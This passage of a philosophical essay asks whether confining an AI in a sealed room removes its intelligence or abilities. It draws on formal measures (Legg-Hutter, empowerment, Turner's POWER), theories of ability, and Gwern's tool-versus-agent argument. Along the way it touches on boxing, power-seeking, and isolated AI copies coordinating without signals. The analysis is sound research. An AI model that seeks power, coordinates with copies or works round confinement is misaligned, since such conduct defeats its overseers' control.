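| Human, yes or no only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.225 |

The restricted AI's score of 0.375 is below the unrestricted human's, but this doesn't show that the AI is now less intelligent, since the human scores only 0.225 under the same limit. An examiner would learn little about which of two candidates knew more if one could write essays and the other could only nod. Comparing intellects requires equal interfaces, meaning the same inputs and the same ways to respond.

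Chen uses a similar rule to answer the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI systems cannot be truly intelligent because intelligence requires a body. Chen's proposed test gives people and machines the same means of acting.

One can equalise the interfaces by freeing the AI or by restricting the human. The AI wins both ways here, but in other cases it might not. An AI whose whole advantage lay in long, precise answers might lose its lead if both sides could only nod. With no channel at all, a genius and a fool get identical results, and a narrow channel also hides differences between minds, so the unrestricted comparison is more informative.

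Under the yes-or-no limit, the agent's score depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. A filter could impose this limit by reducing everything the AI sends to a yes or a no. If the filter is part of the environment, the AI's own score is still 0.875, and 0.375 measures how well it does in a poorer set of environments. If the filter is part of the agent, the AI and filter together form a new policy, which scores 0.375. The behaviour is the same in both descriptions. Confinement by definition leaves the system unchanged, so the filter belongs with the environment. If engineers had instead trained the AI to answer only yes or no, they would have changed π itself.

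### Why "the best it can do" is not enough

A test could avoid the problem of unequal interfaces by counting a system as superintelligent if no other policy could do better with the actions available to it. This test is close to Arbital's comparison of policies, which even a brick can pass.

Any system with only one available action, such as a doorstop, would also pass, because its only possible policy is automatically the best one. This has the perverse result that a company could make its worst product optimal by disabling every button except one.

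Optimality is no longer trivial once an agent has two actions. Given time, the lamp machine can spell out any message, but nearly all messages are useless to somebody who has asked a hard question, and picking the best one could take a lot of intelligence. Being optimal is evidence of intelligence only if other available policies would have earned less, which is not the case in the room where every policy earns 0.1.

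*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", under which the best program for a given computer is the one that does best across a set of environments within that computer's speed and memory. At each step the program gets a short slice of time, say a hundredth of a second, and if it has no action ready, a default action is used instead. This is a sensible standard for an engineer choosing a program for a computer they already have. As a definition of intelligence, it would have a milder form of the doorstop's problem, since the best possible program for a pocket calculator would also be optimal.

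### When the room runs the mind

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computing out of their definition of intelligence. Their environments don't change until the agent acts, however long it takes to think. They argue that a rat with human-level learning and problem solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. So halving the speed of a boxed machine's processors doesn't change its score, provided the machine eventually gives the same answers.

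Orseau and Ring object that the real world keeps changing while an agent thinks. The traditional framework puts the agent's thinking outside the world it acts on, which reminds them of dualism, the view that mind and body are separate. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that a program on a computer is part of the world, and that the world computes it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant likewise observe that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment.

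Orseau and Ring put the agent into the world in two stages. They begin by placing its code and memory inside the environment, which can then read and rewrite them, while an outside device still does the computing. Even this much rules out an agent that does as well as every other agent everywhere, because for any agent there is an environment that always pays it nothing and pays all the others in full. They then let the environment do the computing as well, so that it determines how much thinking the agent gets. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an agent is:

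V(h) = Σ_p ρ(p | h) [γ_t u(h, p) + V(h, p)]

Here h is the sequence of states that the agent's code has gone through so far, and p is a possible next state. ρ is the probability that the world produces p, u is the utility of the result, and γ_t is the importance of that moment. The formula has no separate step for choosing actions, because the world computes the agent's choices along with everything else. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

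Under this formula, a box that cuts a machine's electricity or memory can change the machine's score. A chess program that plays against the clock may lose if it has only a tenth of its usual processors, even though its code is the same. The locked-door result holds for the sealed room only because the processors there run at full speed.

A box can raise the value too. One of Orseau and Ring's examples is an agent made of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. The agent earns 1 for each step that a pattern called its "heart" survives, and small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. A clever agent might learn to avoid the gliders, but a wall that kept them out would give even a very stupid agent a high value. The formula therefore measures how well a program fares in a particular world, and intelligence is only one reason for faring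 well. That suits Orseau and Ring, who want to find the program that would work best if somebody ran it in our world, but it makes the formula a poorer guide to how clever a boxed machine is.

### The perfect agent has no place in its own theory

AIXI, an agent Hutter designed before he and Legg proposed the measure, has the highest possible Υ. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates those probabilities as observations come in and always chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. In the room where every agent earns 0.1, AIXI also earns 0.1, but its Υ is still the maximum.

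No computer can run AIXI. Orseau and Ring note that an actual agent built to its definition would compute forever and never act. AIXI considers only computable environments, and because it is not itself computable, it can't consider one that contains it. It can form hypotheses about walls and guards, but none in which its own computation takes place inside the walls. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* similarly objects that this theory defines intelligence only by constructing an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. A boxed machine, by contrast, has to fit inside its environment.

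Putting the agent back into its world also causes problems. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, agree that Orseau and Ring's framework fits reality better. But they show, in one model based on formal logic, that an agent reasoning about future versions of itself can put off an important task forever.

Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI's theory to agents inside the world. Their agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", each combining an environment with the agent's own policy, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. For the predictions to become accurate, the true universe has to be among the hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when several agents model one another. Adding one agent's policy to another's hypotheses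 changes the second agent's best policy, which the first agent must then model, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with a prediction method that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same method.

Their theory implies that two copies of an embedded agent in separate sealed rooms could coordinate without any signal between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A conventional agent playing against an identical copy of itself betrays the copy, but an embedded agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

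This extension alone does not make an agent's intelligence depend on the room it is in. A universe is still a policy combined with an environment, so one can keep the policy, change the environment and get the same locked-door result. The dependence comes from Orseau and Ring's limits on computing.

### Measures of power

Power is how much a system can change the world from where it stands, and it has formal measures of its own. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed one from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as messages and its later observations as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

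E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors read afterwards, and I is their mutual information, which is how many bits of information the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a later introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. It is 3 bits with eight outcomes and 0 bits with one. The AI from the toy example scores 0.875 on Legg and Hutter's measure in both places.

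In an early illustration, an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. On an open grid, the 3,125 possible sequences of five moves end on 61 different squares, so the agent has about 5.9 bits of empowerment. Inside a one-square cell, every sequence ends in the same place, so the agent has 0 bits. Salge and colleagues remark that, from this perspective, losing all empowerment is equivalent to death.

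*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to a human acting alongside a robot and gives an upper limit for it. Over T steps, empowerment cannot exceed T times the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions. The lamp machine therefore has at most one bit of empowerment per answer. The doorstop has only one action, so its empowerment is zero even though it is optimal.

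Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment to include only influence that the agent can later perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but this control doesn't count if the person never perceives the result. By the same rule, a machine that prints instructions and gets no feedback has no empowerment, even if a reader follows the instructions and builds a weapon. Anyone worried about a confined AI would want to count that influence, so the version in *Goal Revelation*, which uses future states of the world instead of sensor readings, is more suitable.

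Empowerment also does not depend on how clever the agent is. The calculation assumes that the agent can choose any sequence of actions, including brilliant ones it would never think of. A fool and a superhuman persuader at identical keyboards therefore have the same empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment.

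In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a measure that starts from a state's "average optimal value", the most reward an ideal agent could collect from that state, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each possible outcome has a reward drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and ignore any discount for delay. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the best of three gets 3/4, and one that can choose the best of eight gets 8/9. The prisoner's value is above zero because some goals happen to be satisfied inside the cell.

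Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), identifies some problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. For instance, the average includes the reward for the agent's starting state, which the agent cannot control. The final measure, POWER, adjusts for these problems. Turner and colleagues prove that states with "more options", in a precise sense, have more POWER. Locking a door removes options, so it will normally lower an agent's POWER even though its policy is the same.

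POWER assumes an ideal agent, so it too gives the fool and the persuader the same value. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also defines a "suboptimal" version for agents that choose less well. This version is closest to the ordinary meaning of power because it depends on both the agent's skill and its situation. A superhuman persuader would have more of this power than a fool facing the same reader, but would lose most of it if the reader left the room.

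## Does a system keep an ability it has no chance to use?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to an agent in a sealed room and to an identical agent outside it, because it leaves out the agent's actual surroundings. Definitions in ordinary words give a less clear answer, because several of them depend on what "can" means. Philosophers have argued about that word since the early twentieth century, mostly in debates about free will, and their distinctions apply rather well to an agent in a sealed room.

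### A tennis player without a racket

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which John Maier and Sophie Kikkert revised in 2025, compares two tennis players with the same training. One is at the service line with a ball and a racket, and nothing prevents her from serving. She has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from a court and has no racket, so she has only the general ability. The silent machine is like the second player. It has the general ability to explain a proof to a mathematician, but not the specific ability, because it has no way to contact one.

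A system can plausibly keep an ability it has no chance to use. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele, who said he was able to golf, but not just then, because he was in his office and it was too small for a golf course. Kittle argues that if being in the office took away the ability, we couldn't distinguish Mele from somebody who had never learned to golf. Similarly, it would be odd to call a superintelligence and a pocket calculator equally able just because neither produces any output.

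Kadri Vihvelin draws a slightly different distinction, between narrow and wide abilities. A narrow ability depends only on what the agent is like inside, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. If engineers copied the silent machine exactly and put the copy in an office with a telephone, the two machines would have the same narrow abilities, but only the copy would have the wide ability to negotiate a contract.

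This distinction resembles the one between general and specific ability, and Kittle treats "narrow" as roughly Vihvelin's word for "general", but a person can temporarily lose a narrow ability while keeping the general one. If somebody slips our tennis player a strong sedative, she lacks the narrow ability to serve for the next few hours, because the drug has changed her body. She still has the general ability, since she has the narrow one at most other times. A machine halfway through a botched software update is in the same state. Confinement by definition leaves a machine unchanged, so the sealed machine keeps both its narrow and its general abilities.

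Kittle adds that an ability can be general in another sense, by covering a wide range of circumstances. In his example, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one song by the band Orbital, but Margot can do it to any music. Both have the general ability even when no music is playing, but Margot's covers far more situations. Kittle concludes that "is able to memorise a pack of cards" doesn't identify a useful ability until we specify the circumstances, actual or not, in which to judge the attempt.

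A referee worried that this makes abilities too easy to have, since almost any mediocre player could claim the ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that this is a genuine ability, but a different one from the ability to beat a champion. Similarly, a machine that outperforms experts only when they get thirty seconds per question has a genuine ability, but not the ability to outperform experts in general. Anyone who calls a sealed machine superintelligent because it would beat the experts "given the chance" therefore needs to specify what that chance would be. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" suggests that it should cover a great many situations, with experts who are awake and properly equipped.

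### Would it succeed if it tried?

According to a simple theory of ability, which philosophers call the conditional analysis, S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. This gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. I can whistle because I would whistle if I tried, and I can't lift a bus because I would fail. The idea is at least as old as David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that this sort of liberty belongs to "every one who is not a prisoner and in chains".

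Like a prisoner, the silent machine fails the analysis, because it would produce no output if it tried to explain its proof to somebody. The lamp machine passes, though its explanation might take days.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples. A good golfer who misses an easy putt surely had the ability to make it, but she tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described the opposite problem. Someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, would take one if he chose to, so the conditional is true. But he lacks the ability because he is incapable of choosing to.

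Don Locke defended the analysis by restricting it to specific abilities. The golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt on that occasion but kept her general ability to sink putts like it. This restriction also gives a sensible result for the silent machine, which does lack the specific ability to explain anything to anyone. It does not resolve the case of the man with the sweets.

A more ambitious repair begins with dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, which a thing can have without ever showing them. Vetter observes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that a vase packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if it fell. Philosophers call the bubble wrap a mask, meaning something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Michael Fara proposed that an agent has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do A when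 she tries to in those circumstances. On this account, a gust of wind that carries off the golfer's ball is a mask, and so is the sealed room. The machine is disposed to explain its proofs in circumstances that include a screen and a reader, and it keeps that disposition inside the sealed room.

Other interferences change the thing itself at the moment of the test. The Stanford entry gives the example of a glass that would turn to steel if anyone were about to strike it. The laboratory could similarly install a device that erases the machine's memory as soon as somebody plugs in a cable. The machine would then fail any test that began with plugging in a cable, but it would keep its knowledge until that moment. Vihvelin's version of the repair handles such cases by asking what would happen if the agent tried while keeping its current internal properties.

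Randolph Clarke objects that these theories describe something other than ability. If a mask would stop me from acting, and neither the mask nor its effect is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I'm unable to act, even if I have the right dispositions. Clarke is right about this ordinary sense, and it matters a great deal in deciding whom to blame. A doctor locked in a cellar by kidnappers isn't responsible for missing an operation, but being locked up doesn't make her incompetent.

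Vetter's objection is more troublesome for anyone who wants to use these theories to understand intelligence. We often exercise abilities without trying to. Vetter scratched her nose while thinking about a sentence, and a cyclist on a wet road makes small corrections without choosing them. Vetter's ability to play absent-mindedly with her jewellery disappears if she tries to use it. A lot of intelligence works this way. A good editor notices that two paragraphs contradict each other without trying to. A theory that defines ability by what happens when someone tries fits such abilities awkwardly, whether or not the editor is in a sealed room.

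### "Can", relative to which facts?

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) explains the word "can" using the example of Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather. Tim can kill him, since he has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear view, but Tim also can't, because his grandfather lived until 1957. Lewis argues that both are true, because saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts.

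In his other example, which is closer to our subject, an ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, relative to the same kind of facts about himself. But he has never learned the language, and relative to that fact he can't speak it, so he warns us not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. He tells his readers to choose one set of facts and not to waver between them.

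The sealed room adds a third layer, the surroundings. The Finn in the village where nobody else speaks Finnish has the larynx and the training to hold a conversation in Finnish, but she has nobody to talk to. Similarly, the silent machine can persuade, teach and negotiate if we consider only its program and hardware, but it can't if we also consider that nothing leaves the room.

The argument from goals makes the mistake Lewis warned against. Its premise that a confined system can achieve no goals is true only if we count the facts about the room, but its premise that a system that can achieve no goals has no intelligence is plausible only if we leave those facts out. Somebody could count them in both premises without contradiction, but "intelligence" would then mean roughly what most people mean by "power".

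In the special issue for the fiftieth anniversary of Lewis's theory, which opens with Garrett and Joaquin's *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026), Brian Garrett points out that his speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Trump is President. Lewis's theory therefore seems to imply that, relative to that fact, Garrett can speak Finnish, which is absurd. Likewise, a pocket calculator's winning a trade negotiation is logically compatible with the room's being painted green. The facts we hold fixed must therefore include whatever determines how well the performer would perform, which for a machine means at least its program, its hardware and the laws of nature. We can then vary the door, the screen and the reader, provided that none of these does the machine's thinking for it.

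Garrett also reports James Van Cleve's objection that if "can" is always relative to a set of facts, and no set is better than any other, then there is no answer to whether a man facing a crocodile can escape. He can relative to some facts but not others, which doesn't help him. But the man's purpose settles which facts matter, because he wants to know what he can do with this crocodile on this riverbank. A guard who wonders whether to unlock the sealed room has a different purpose. He already knows what the machine can do with the door shut, and needs to know what it could do with the door open.

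Maier and Kikkert raise a deeper worry about letting context decide whether someone has an ability. If a thief has stolen Jane's bicycle, we may say that she can ride a bike or that she can't, depending on what interests us. But it seems wrong that Jane's abilities should depend on what we are talking about. The sealed-room case doesn't require this, because the machine's properties and location stay the same whichever question people ask about it.

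Garrett discusses another theory, from notes that came to light after Lewis's death. On this theory, a person is able to do something if there are no obstacles, and an obstacle is a preventer that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". Thick walls with no cable through them are an obstacle in this sense, so the silent machine is unable to talk to anybody. A filter that blocks a question but lets the same question through in different words is probably not an obstacle, so a machine behind one would be able to talk. The theory seems a good account of what a guard should worry about, but it has little to do with how clever the machine is.

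### Understanding French and speaking it

So far I have called all these powers abilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word only for powers that relate an agent to an action. Speaking a French sentence is an action, so the power to speak French is an ability. Understanding a French sentence typically isn't an action, because a French speaker who overhears one on a train simply understands it. The power to understand French is therefore not an ability in this sense.

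If intelligence resembles understanding, the dispute about opportunity matters a little less. The silent machine still receives questions and understands them, and a screen would not help it understand them better.

If intelligence resembles speaking, confinement matters more, but we should still separate actions done in the head from actions that involve other people. Vetter's examples of abilities include solving mathematical equations and reconsidering one's decisions, which are actions that need no audience. The silent machine can prove a theorem or plan a campaign right now, so it has even the specific ability to do such tasks. It lacks the specific ability to teach, cross-examine, negotiate or comfort, because these require other people.

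Intelligence, as most people use the word, includes understanding, mental action and outward action. Seeing that an argument fails is a form of understanding, like understanding French, while constructing a better argument is a mental action. Winning round a hostile committee takes both, as well as talking. Someone who counts only specific abilities must still credit the silent machine with mathematics, strategy and most of theoretical physics. They can deny that it is a superintelligence only because the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition include social ones. If general abilities count, the machine has the social abilities too.

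The line between actions and other events is contentious, as Maier and Kikkert admit. Some philosophers of knowledge, such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco, use "ability" more broadly to include powers such as sight. On their view, as Vetter interprets it, an ability is roughly a disposition to succeed at something if one does it at all. Understanding French could then count as an ability. The silent machine would still have its ability in this broader sense, since it is still disposed to answer well if it answers.

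### The glass and the key

The argument so far has treated intelligence like the fragility of a glass, which doesn't depend on where the glass is. But some dispositions seem to be different. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. A key loses its power to open a certain front door if a locksmith changes the lock, though nobody has touched the key. Likewise, a town stops being vulnerable when its inhabitants build a fortress around it, even if every house in it stays the same.

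A key loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock. If superintelligence is like that power, unplugging a cable could remove it. This comparison is the best philosophical support I know of for the claim that a technician can switch superintelligence on and off from outside.

In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) lists Mark Johnston, George Molnar and Lewis among the defenders of the opposing view, that all dispositions are intrinsic. Park gives three reasons for preferring his own definition to McKitrick's: it is simpler, it agrees with the usual definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic properties, and it fits the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. A glass alone in the universe does seem fragile. It's less clear that a key alone in the universe could open the front door of a particular house, so the intuition may depend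 on examples like the glass.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis remarks that if he and a certain yellow disc came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. We can assign that disposition to the disc, to Lewis or to the pair. This suggests a way to answer the question, because a key and a lock are also a pair. The key by itself has the power to turn any lock of a certain shape, and a locksmith can remove that power only by filing the key. The power to open a particular door belongs to the key and the door together.

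If a confined AI could out-negotiate any human who sat down with it on equal terms, that ability would be like a key's power to turn locks of a certain shape. Whether it could win next Tuesday's talks in Geneva would depend on whether anyone invited it, so that ability is like the key's power to open a particular door. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares intellects across domains and doesn't mention any particular talks, so superintelligence is more like the first ability.

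Superintelligence does depend on the machine's surroundings in one respect, because the word compares the machine with human beings. If people became much cleverer, through drugs or genetic engineering, a machine that had sat untouched in its room for a century might no longer greatly exceed them. It would then have stopped being superintelligent without changing at all, much as a key stops opening a door when somebody changes the lock. But sealing the room does not change how intelligent people are, so confinement does not take away superintelligence in this way.

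Some individual skills may also be more like the key than the glass. Kittle takes an example from the sociologist Harry Collins, who notes that cycling through busy traffic involves making the right kind of eye contact with drivers. What counts as right may differ between countries, so a confident cyclist from one place might do badly in another. Persuasion surely depends on local manners even more than cycling does, whereas a proof that works in one country works in all of them. So when we say that the machine would outdo people at social skills, it matters which people we mean.

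### What a machine-learning model is able to do

Philosophers developed these theories for people, and it isn't obvious that a computer program tries to do anything. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine-learning models, using large language models as their example. They propose, roughly, that a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

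They explain background conditions with a man called Kevin, who can distinguish Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. For a language model, background conditions include the wording of the question and the method for choosing words from the probabilities the model calculates. A model may fail under one wording and succeed under another, and it counts as able if it succeeds under just one suitable set of conditions.

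Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They don't mean that the model has a will. They propose testing for trying by changing the question. Suppose that someone asks a model for 23 + 34, and it replies 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the question becomes 24 + 34, and should stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. Now suppose that the user had first told it to reply 57 to everything. The answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but changing the numbers makes no difference, so the model wasn't trying to add.

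Evaluators following this method discard the outputs that weren't attempts and measure how often the rest succeed. Many definitions of capability in machine learning don't exclude non-attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if its probability of success is above a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Under either definition, a model that understood chemistry perfectly but declined every chemistry question would have no chemistry capability for as long as it kept declining. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, its refusals don't count against it because they aren't failed attempts. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, however, that if it made only a handful of attempts,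 there would be little evidence that it could do chemistry.

Harding and Sharadin's account applies almost directly to the sealed room, through their example of a perfect content filter, a separate program that blocks all of a model's harmful outputs before a user sees them. The model still has what they call the generic ability to produce the harmful material, and the filter masks that ability as bubble wrap masks the fragility of the vase. The model lacks the "deployment-specific" ability to produce the material for users in that setting, and the combination of model and filter lacks the ability altogether. A room that lets nothing out is a perfect filter for every output, so the model inside keeps its abilities while the model and room together have almost none.

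A setting can also make a model look more capable than it is. If Kevin had merely memorised which vases were forgeries, he could still work for an auctioneer who sold only those vases. He would have an ability specific to that auction house, but no general skill at spotting forgeries. Similarly, an operator who asked a boxed machine only familiar questions might mistake a good memory for great intelligence.

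One of several difficulties for the account is a model whose training worked so well that it never attempted a harmful task, whatever anyone typed. It resembles the man who can't choose a red sweet. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin are somewhat inclined to say that it has lost the ability. They suggest adopting a condition from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some action by which the agent would succeed be "practically available" to it. For a text-only model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to performing it. Boiling an egg is then unavailable to a text-only model, whether or not it is sealed in, but writing a proof is available even to the silent machine, if we count the text it produces inside the room.

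Another difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core and treat filters and other additions as background conditions. But they also suggest that a feature which stays the same in every evaluation may reasonably count as part of the model. By that rule, if engineers built the lamp machine behind its lamp and never tested it any other way, the lamp would be part of the machine, and the machine's abilities would be modest. If an engineer then tested it once with a screen, the lamp would become a background condition, and the machine would turn out to have had far greater abilities all along. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a convention, to be settled by what is useful in evaluation. That is reasonable for comparing products, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know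 what the machine behind the lamp can do.

Finally, their test for trying looks for the best explanation of a model's outputs. They concede that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. The silent machine produces no outputs to explain. It can still have the ability under their definition, because the definition concerns what it would do in some suitable conditions, but their behavioural test can't begin until somebody gives the machine a way to answer.

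## Does cutting a system off from the world make it less intelligent?

The silent machine keeps its abilities when it is first cut off, because nobody has altered it. A critic could accept this and still object that the machine may not develop much afterwards, just as children who never leave one room don't usually become great scholars.

Suppose engineers copy a superintelligent program on 1 January, seal one copy in a room, and give the other a network connection, a laboratory and a staff. On that day the two copies are equally intelligent. Ten years later, the free copy has run thousands of experiments, while the sealed copy has had only its own thoughts and whatever files people sent in. The sealed copy need not have got worse. A prisoner in solitary confinement may deteriorate, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can stop for any length of time and that its owner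 can restore it exactly from a backup. The open question is how far the free copy has pulled ahead, and in which subjects.

### Gwern's argument for letting AIs act

The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, contrasts a "tool AI", which supplies information and leaves people to act on it, with an "agent AI", which acts for itself. Some people hoped that a tool could be just as intelligent as an agent and much safer. Gwern expects it to be less intelligent, for roughly these reasons:

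1. Learning is full of choices, such as which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next.
2. Good choices teach a system far more than the same amount of data or computation used at random.
3. A system that can act and see the results can learn to choose well.
4. So a system that can act will become more intelligent than one that can't.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a plastic softens. If the measurements are taken at random temperatures, she will need about a thousand of them. If she picks the temperatures herself, she can start at 50, see whether the plastic is soft, and keep halving the range, so ten measurements are enough. In the general version that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed to reach an error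 rate of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading human players at Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in the records.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can behave exactly like a tool by only answering questions, and it can act whenever acting would help. It will therefore match or beat the tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern concedes that somebody could accept this and still think the two equally intelligent, since the proof allows for a tie.

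A sealed machine can take most of the actions on Gwern's list because they happen inside the computer. They include concentrating on part of an input, working longer on a hard problem, choosing which stored examples to learn from, and redesigning the network itself. AlphaGo could have played itself millions of times without a network connection, because the rules of Go are short and a program can apply them. But it could not have learned from any amount of play when the plastic softens. Isolation hinders a learner little in subjects where it already has the rules, but a great deal where it would have to learn them from nature.

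A confined AI, unlike a tool AI, may be a full agent with very little to act on. Engineers could train an agent in the outside world for years and then confine it, and it would keep everything it had learned by acting. Gwern's argument is therefore a reason to expect the agent to improve more slowly after confinement, but not to think that confinement itself made it less intelligent.

How much slower the machine learns depends on its output channel. The machine with the screen can ask its reader to heat the plastic to 50 degrees and type in the result, so it learns as fast as the reader works. The lamp machine can do the same if somebody thinks to ask whether the next test should be hotter. The silent machine has to take whatever data it gets, like the chemist with the random measurements.

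Even an endless supply of recordings may not make up for being unable to act on the world. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else make decisions can be insufficient for learning to make them oneself. Suppose hospital records show a higher death rate among patients who took a certain drug. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it only to the sickest patients. If nobody recorded how sick the patients were, no amount of reading will show which explanation is right. A trial that assigned the drug at random would, but a sealed system could only design that trial, not run it.

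Gwern also makes an economic argument, which concerns power more than intellect. If half the delay in a trading system comes from a person approving each trade, better software alone can make the system at most twice as fast. Firms will therefore want to remove the person. Gwern links to a contrary view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win in the market.

### How much can a mind learn from a falling apple?

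Perhaps a great enough intellect needs hardly any data, in which case sealing it off would barely limit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes this case. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. They send 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks, then stop for ten years. People work out that the bits form a picture of a place with different physics. After a second picture and later a third arrive, they deduce a good deal of that physics from tiny changes between the pictures.

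Yudkowsky thinks even these people are slow. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He means that the machine would be considering the theory, though it might rank Newton's simpler one higher.

The argument depends on counting bits. On average, one extra bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So four million bits could, at best, pick out one possibility from 2 to the power of four million, and the laws of physics can be written down in far fewer bits. Yudkowsky accepts that repeated bits add nothing and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks the theoretical limit on what can be inferred is far above anything people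 have achieved.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 with a calculation. According to Newton, all objects attract one another, so a film of two falling apples should in principle contain evidence of that attraction. For apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the force is:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) In ten seconds, each apple would drift about 1.3 nanometres towards the other, about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. If a pixel covers a fifth of a millimetre, that is about 1/150,000 of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is several billion times the force between the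 apples.

The film even seems to count against Newton's theory, because the apples fall side by side without moving towards each other. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything. To find the right explanation, the machine would have to suppose that something off screen was about ten trillion trillion times heavier than an apple. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Astronomers came to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's because of evidence such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

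titotal's post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. Neither theory of gravity is in the software that produced them, so a machine that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims that the machine would think of the theory, while titotal mostly shows that it could not find out whether the theory was true. Coming up with the theory is largely a matter of mathematics, and as Yudkowsky notes, Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. A sealed mind might therefore have the true laws of physics among many candidates but be unable to tell which were true. titotal also allows that an AI with all the information human physicists had would reach their conclusions much faster.

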